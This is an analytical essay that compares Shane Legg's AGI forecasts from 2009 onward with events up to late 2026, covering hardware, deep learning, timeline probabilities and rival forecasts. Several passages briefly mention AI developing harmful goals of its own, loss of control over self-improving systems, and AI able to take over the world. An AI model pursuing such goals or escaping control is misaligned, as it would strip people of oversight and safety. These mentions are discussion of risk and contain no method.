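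If people do the first scaling, they can still decide how fast to go and whether to stop. That makes the late safety work in "Funding safe AGI" more realistic than if the machine took over its own development at human level, but it doesn't make it likely, because a team in an arms race has little reason to stop.

When asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, Legg called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, let alone how a human-level AI would work. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but expected an abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

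A reader replied that understanding AGI is different from trying to build it. Researchers could study a range of possible designs, check that the whole range is safe, and only then explore within it. This is a good objection to the idea that safety research must wait until somebody builds an AGI. It is weaker as a practical plan because nobody in 2011 could say which range contained a design that would work, and proving the wrong range safe would not protect anyone from the AGI that other people built.

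### Legg's later position

At DeepMind, Legg worked on safety inside a company that was trying to build AGI, which was roughly what he had urged in 2008. According to TIME, he led its technical safety team for AGI, which tries to ensure that powerful AI systems behave as their creators intend and do not develop harmful goals of their own. In job interviews, he brought up how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose, partly to see how applicants reacted. Many found this "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future.

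By 2023 Legg was more hopeful about safety than he had been on the blog. He gave a 70% chance that he and others would have solved the problem of making AI systems behave as their creators intend by 2028. "I have a feeling this is doable," he told TIME, adding that the solution might look obvious in hindsight. He argued that later work had dealt with many of the difficulties early researchers foresaw, such as getting AI systems to understand human values, and that many pessimists had not updated their views. But this goal is easier than the proof of friendliness he had talked about earlier, which would have to show that a system will stay safe at any level of intelligence.

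Even so, the estimate leaves a 30% chance of having no solution by the end of 2028, and Legg also stood by even odds of human-level AI by then. If the two events were independent, there would be a 15% chance of having human-level AI without a solution at that point (0.5 × 0.3). They probably aren't independent, because more capable AI might help researchers solve the problem, but faster progress would also leave them less time. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, an American polling and advocacy group, told TIME that the risks justified halting the development of ever more powerful systems.

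In September 2026 Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. The three directors called this "a critical moment to ensure we build AGI safely" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). They named cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns and warned of a possible loss of control over future self-improving systems.

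Legg told the Financial Times that AI's capabilities must not outpace safety controls. Dario Amodei, the head of the rival laboratory Anthropic, had just said that the industry must slow its releases of the most advanced models, though not pause them. Legg called the proposal "worth considering". In 2008 he had objected that a project that slows down for safety will lose to those that do not. That objection is much weaker if the whole industry slows down, but this would require all the leading laboratories to keep to the slower pace.

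## The forecasts compared with events, 2012 to December 2026

Legg's hardware forecast is the easiest to check. In 2009 he expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10^18 operations a second by 2020. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the first to do so in the Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, in May 2022, about two years late. However, the ranking is based on high-precision arithmetic, and neural networks need much less precision. Japan's Fugaku had already passed 10^18 on a lower-precision test in June 2020.

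The same distinction matters for his next figure, 10^20 operations per second before 2030. El Capitan, which took first place in the Top500 in November 2024, reached less than a fiftieth of that. But in the same year the company xAI opened a cluster of about 100,000 Nvidia chips, which had a combined peak speed of about 10^20 operations per second at the low precision used in training AI.

Legg also assumed in his Halloween talk that desktop machines would reach 10^15 operations a second by the early 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers that went on sale in October 2022, performs about 8 × 10^13 operations a second at ordinary precision. Nvidia's figure for 8-bit arithmetic, with a shortcut that skips zeros, is about 1.3 × 10^15. So the assumption held only for the kind of arithmetic that neural networks use, which is the kind an AGI designer would care about.

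His conclusion that computing power was unlikely to remain the issue has held up less well. Researchers found that language models kept improving when trained with more computation, and the leading laboratories have competed for chips ever since.

### What filled the role of the cortex

In 2009, Legg guessed that deep belief networks and related methods would produce something that could serve as a cortex within ten years. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, took on that role, but mostly without deep belief networks. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify objects in photographs, by a wide margin. Their network learned all its layers together from labelled photographs, rather than one at a time. When Patel suggested that the forecast came before deep learning, Legg corrected him, saying that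 the field was getting started around 2008.

In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. It combined a deep network with a form of temporal difference learning, the kind of reward learning that Legg had pointed to in the brain. The program was close to a small-scale version of the 2009 design. But DeepMind had to train a new network for each game, so the program could not apply what it had learned in one game to another. The milestone Legg had given LessWrong in 2011 included that ability.

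Legg told Patel that large language models fitted the theory in his thesis. A model that predicts text extremely well is a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction, and Hutter's ideal agent adds search and a reward signal to such a predictor. Legg also compared the models of 2023 with the brain. Text in a model's context window, the material it can consult while answering, resembles working memory, and the model's weights resemble the cortex, which learns general patterns slowly. The models had no equivalent of the hippocampus, which quickly stores particular facts so that people can hear a name today and remember it tomorrow.

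In Legg's own terms, machine learning had produced a reasonable substitute for the cortex by 2023. In 2019, at the end of the ten years he had allowed for this, it was good at recognising images and speech but much weaker at language and planning. This prediction had the least evidence behind it of any part of his 2009 argument. He was right about the direction, but his date was a little early. He was also right that more groups would start AGI projects from about 2015, since OpenAI began in December of that year.

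### Proto-AGI by the end of 2019

Legg's forecast of an impressive proto-AGI by the end of 2019 failed. Most of the abilities existed by then, but in separate systems that nobody had combined. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 wrote passable paragraphs, and another of its networks could turn a Rubik's cube with a robotic hand. Other learned systems recognised images or transcribed speech.

DeepMind came closer in May 2022 with Gato, a single network that played Atari games, captioned images, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It learned about 600 tasks, mostly by imitating recorded examples. Legg had also asked for basic sound processing and the ability to solve simple new problems, but Gato did not process sound and usually needed further training on demonstrations before it could do a new task. It was therefore only a partial match, and it came two and a half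 years late. Legg had forecast that he would see such a system, and nobody built one in time, though one could say in his defence that a laboratory might have built something similar in 2019 if it had wanted to.

The games milestone took longer. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which tests how efficiently AI acquires new skills, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which the player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and plan. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with standard software and 99.9% with software that let the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human. The games use simple coloured grids, which are far easier to take in than raw sights and sounds, and ARC Prize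 warns that a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI. If this still counts as Legg's milestone, his 2011 answer would put human-level AI no later than about 2031.

### From 50% by 2028 to 65% before 2028

In 2023 Legg told Patel that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He evidently meant by the end of 2028, since he joked that someone would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong. Fortune (2025) exaggerated in reporting that 2028 had been his "median forecast" for decades. He first published that date in 2009, as a mean rather than a median.

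Legg repeated his 50% estimate in December 2025, in the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, but this time he applied it to "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. He guessed it was about two years away, though it could be one or five. He expected full AGI, which would cover the whole range of human cognition, including inventing new theories in physics, three to six years after that.

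Legg proposed a two-stage test for minimal AGI. An AI would first attempt thousands of tasks for which the testers know how well people typically do, and a single failure would disqualify it. If it passed, a team would spend a month or two, or longer, looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI cannot, and the team could examine the system's internals. If they found no such task, Legg would say that for practical purposes minimal AGI had arrived.

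This standard is demanding because the AI must have no weakness in ordinary tasks, though it never has to do better than an ordinary person. In December 2025 Legg thought current systems still had several such weaknesses. They were poor at learning new skills over a long period, as a person does in a new job. They also struggled to reason about what they saw, for example to judge which of two cars is bigger when one is further away.

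In September 2026 Legg still put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had just said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said much the same about GPT-6 Astra. Legg thought this premature. According to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS's *DeepMind共同創辦人警告AI發展不能超越安全 籲審慎看待AGI*, he doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, which requires a system to do most economically valuable cognitive work. If Huang and Brockman are right, Legg is among the sceptics he predicted in 2009, who would deny that AGI had arrived when it did.

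On 25 November, in replies on X, he put the chance of minimal AGI "before 2028" at over 50%, and later at 65%. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) noted that one of the field's steadiest forecasters had brought his date forward. "By 2028" seems to have included 2028, whereas "before 2028" ends a year earlier, so Legg both raised the probability and shortened the time allowed.

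### Whether the target is the same

The blog predicted "roughly human level AGI" but never defined the term. Legg treats minimal AGI as the same thing. When the podcast's host asked whether he still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, he said yes and added that people could see the prediction on his blog from 2009.

Legg's wording gives him some support. He told Google DeepMind that full AGI would show that researchers had got "fully to human level", so "roughly" human level is a fair description of the stage before it. The definition he gave Patel in 2023, before he used the word "minimal" for it, was also about what people can typically do.

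But a reader in 2009 could reasonably have taken human-level AGI to include doing science as well as scientists do. That would be closer to full AGI, which Legg's December 2025 estimates put between about 2031 and 2034. His central date would then have become several years later, even though the year he gives is still 2028. The DeepMind Institute, where he is a director and managing editor, defines AGI, according to Constantin, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which also sounds more like full AGI. Minimal AGI is probably the better match for what he wrote, but he settled on that easier reading 16 years after making the forecast.

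### What the 2009 curve implies now

If the target is the same and nothing has met it yet, the original forecast can be updated to today. As before, the calculation is not Legg's own and uses the log-normal curve that fits his mode and mean.

The curve assigns almost exactly half of its probability to dates before early December 2026. It gives a 57% chance of AGI before 2028, which leaves 7 points between those dates. If AGI has not arrived by early December 2026, the chance that it arrives before 2028 is those 7 points divided by the remaining 50, or 14%. The new median is around the middle of 2031. The table repeats the calculation for each date on which Legg gave a figure.

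| Date | Curve: before 2028 | Curve: by the end of 2028 | Legg's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | 57% | 63% | mean of 2028 |
| Late 2023 | 40% | 49% | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | 24% | 35% | 50% by 2028 |
| September 2026 | 16% | 28% | 50% by 2028 |
| 25 November 2026 | 14% | 26% | 65% before 2028 |

Legg's 2023 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 was almost exactly what his curve from 14 years earlier implied, so his view had barely changed. After 2023, each year without AGI should have lowered that probability unless something else raised it. Repeating 50% in December 2025 and September 2026 therefore meant that he expected faster progress than he had in 2023.

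The jump from 14% to 65% is much larger. Someone who started with the curve would need evidence about eleven times as likely to appear if AGI is coming before 2028 as if it isn't. That isn't absurd, since the curve contains nothing learned since 2009 and the progress of language models since then is strong evidence. But the 2009 forecast then lends little support to the new one, which depends almost entirely on what Legg has seen since. The more cautious forecast he gave LessWrong in 2011 would lend it even less, since the same calculation starting from that forecast gives a new median of about 2036.

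The passing of 2025 also counts only slightly against the forecast. It was the most likely single year, but its probability on the curve was only about 7%. Someone who remembers only "AGI in 2025", as Legg first put it, would count the forecast as a miss.

### The evidence of late 2026

The best evidence for a short timeline comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and VentureBeat reports that the organisations behind Lean certified it the next day.

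This achievement belongs at the top of the human range, which Legg had reserved for full AGI. On his scale, machines match ordinary people at everything before they achieve exceptional feats, but AI is achieving some of those feats first. If that continues, the gap between minimal and full AGI could be shorter than the three to six years he expected, because much of the harder work will already be done when minimal AGI arrives. But because exceptional feats can come first, a spectacular proof is little evidence of how soon AI will match ordinary people at everything.

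GPT-6 Astra is less impressive at practical work. According to OpenAI's own figures, which AGI Society lists, it scored 97.6% on the Tier 4 problems of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where the AI has to operate a computer, and only 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores alone do not rule out minimal AGI, because typical people would probably fail some of the tasks too. But under Legg's test, a single failure at something people can typically do is enough to rule it out, and a system that does this much worse on practical tasks than on hard mathematics probably still has such failures.

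Other forecasters give later dates than Legg. Kanchwala reported in August 2026, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, that Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, or between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Hassabis defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, which suggests something harder than minimal AGI. The philosopher Toby Ord told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that his median was 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and would double the speed of scientific progress. He thought it could well take that long, but he could not rule out nine months.

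Ord's milestone is much stricter than minimal AGI, which may explain most of the gap between the two forecasts. Legg expects full AGI within a decade of December 2025, or by the end of 2035. That is only about three years before Ord's median, and Ord has in mind a system "somewhere towards superintelligence", which would be more capable than full AGI.

Recent experience favours the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress most, but AI experts underestimated it too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem like those in the Millennium Prize was about 2054. Todd himself had predicted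 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

Company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Crudely applying the same ratio to Legg, who is a company leader himself, would change his date from the end of 2027 to some time between then and early 2030.

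This evidence is limited because most of Todd's comparisons concern benchmarks and revenue, which AI companies work directly to raise. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Ord's milestone, AI that doubles the speed of scientific progress, is closer to those slow-moving outcomes than to a mathematics test. Someone could therefore have been badly wrong about FrontierMath and still be right to expect a long wait for such AI. This is a good reason to take Ord's 2038 seriously, but a weaker reason to doubt that minimal AGI will arrive in the next few years.

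### One forecaster among many

Many people have predicted dates for human-level AI, so at least one date was likely to look good by 2026. People remember whoever made that forecast and forget others that may have been much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 of the most prominent public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September, one came true and four gave dates that were too early, including Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is tiny and the site chooses predictions for their prominence, but the results show how much the record depends on who chooses the forecasters.

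The best answer to this objection is that Legg was also roughly right about his technical premises on supercomputers, many-layered networks and reward learning, though deep belief networks themselves faded and proto-AGI came late. A person who had merely guessed a lucky date would have no particular reason to be right about the technology as well. But the forecast he repeated for years still counts as only one forecast, and its main event has not happened yet.

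Legg is also helping to build the AGI he forecasts. When Patel asked what effect DeepMind had had, Legg answered, "I think we have accelerated capabilities". He added that DeepMind was not behind ImageNet, which did a lot to attract investment, and that other researchers would probably have made most of the same discoveries before long. If DeepMind did speed up progress, AGI arriving near 2028 would be partly a result of Legg's belief in that date, and so weaker evidence that he had read the trends well in 2009.

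Legg's position now gives him access to unreleased models and to the people building them, which is a reason to take his move from 50% to 65% seriously. It also gives him a conflict of interest, because a short timeline helps an AI company attract money and staff, and denying that a rival's model is AGI benefits Google. Outsiders could check his judgement by running the two-stage test he proposed, if the laboratories let them examine the models closely enough.
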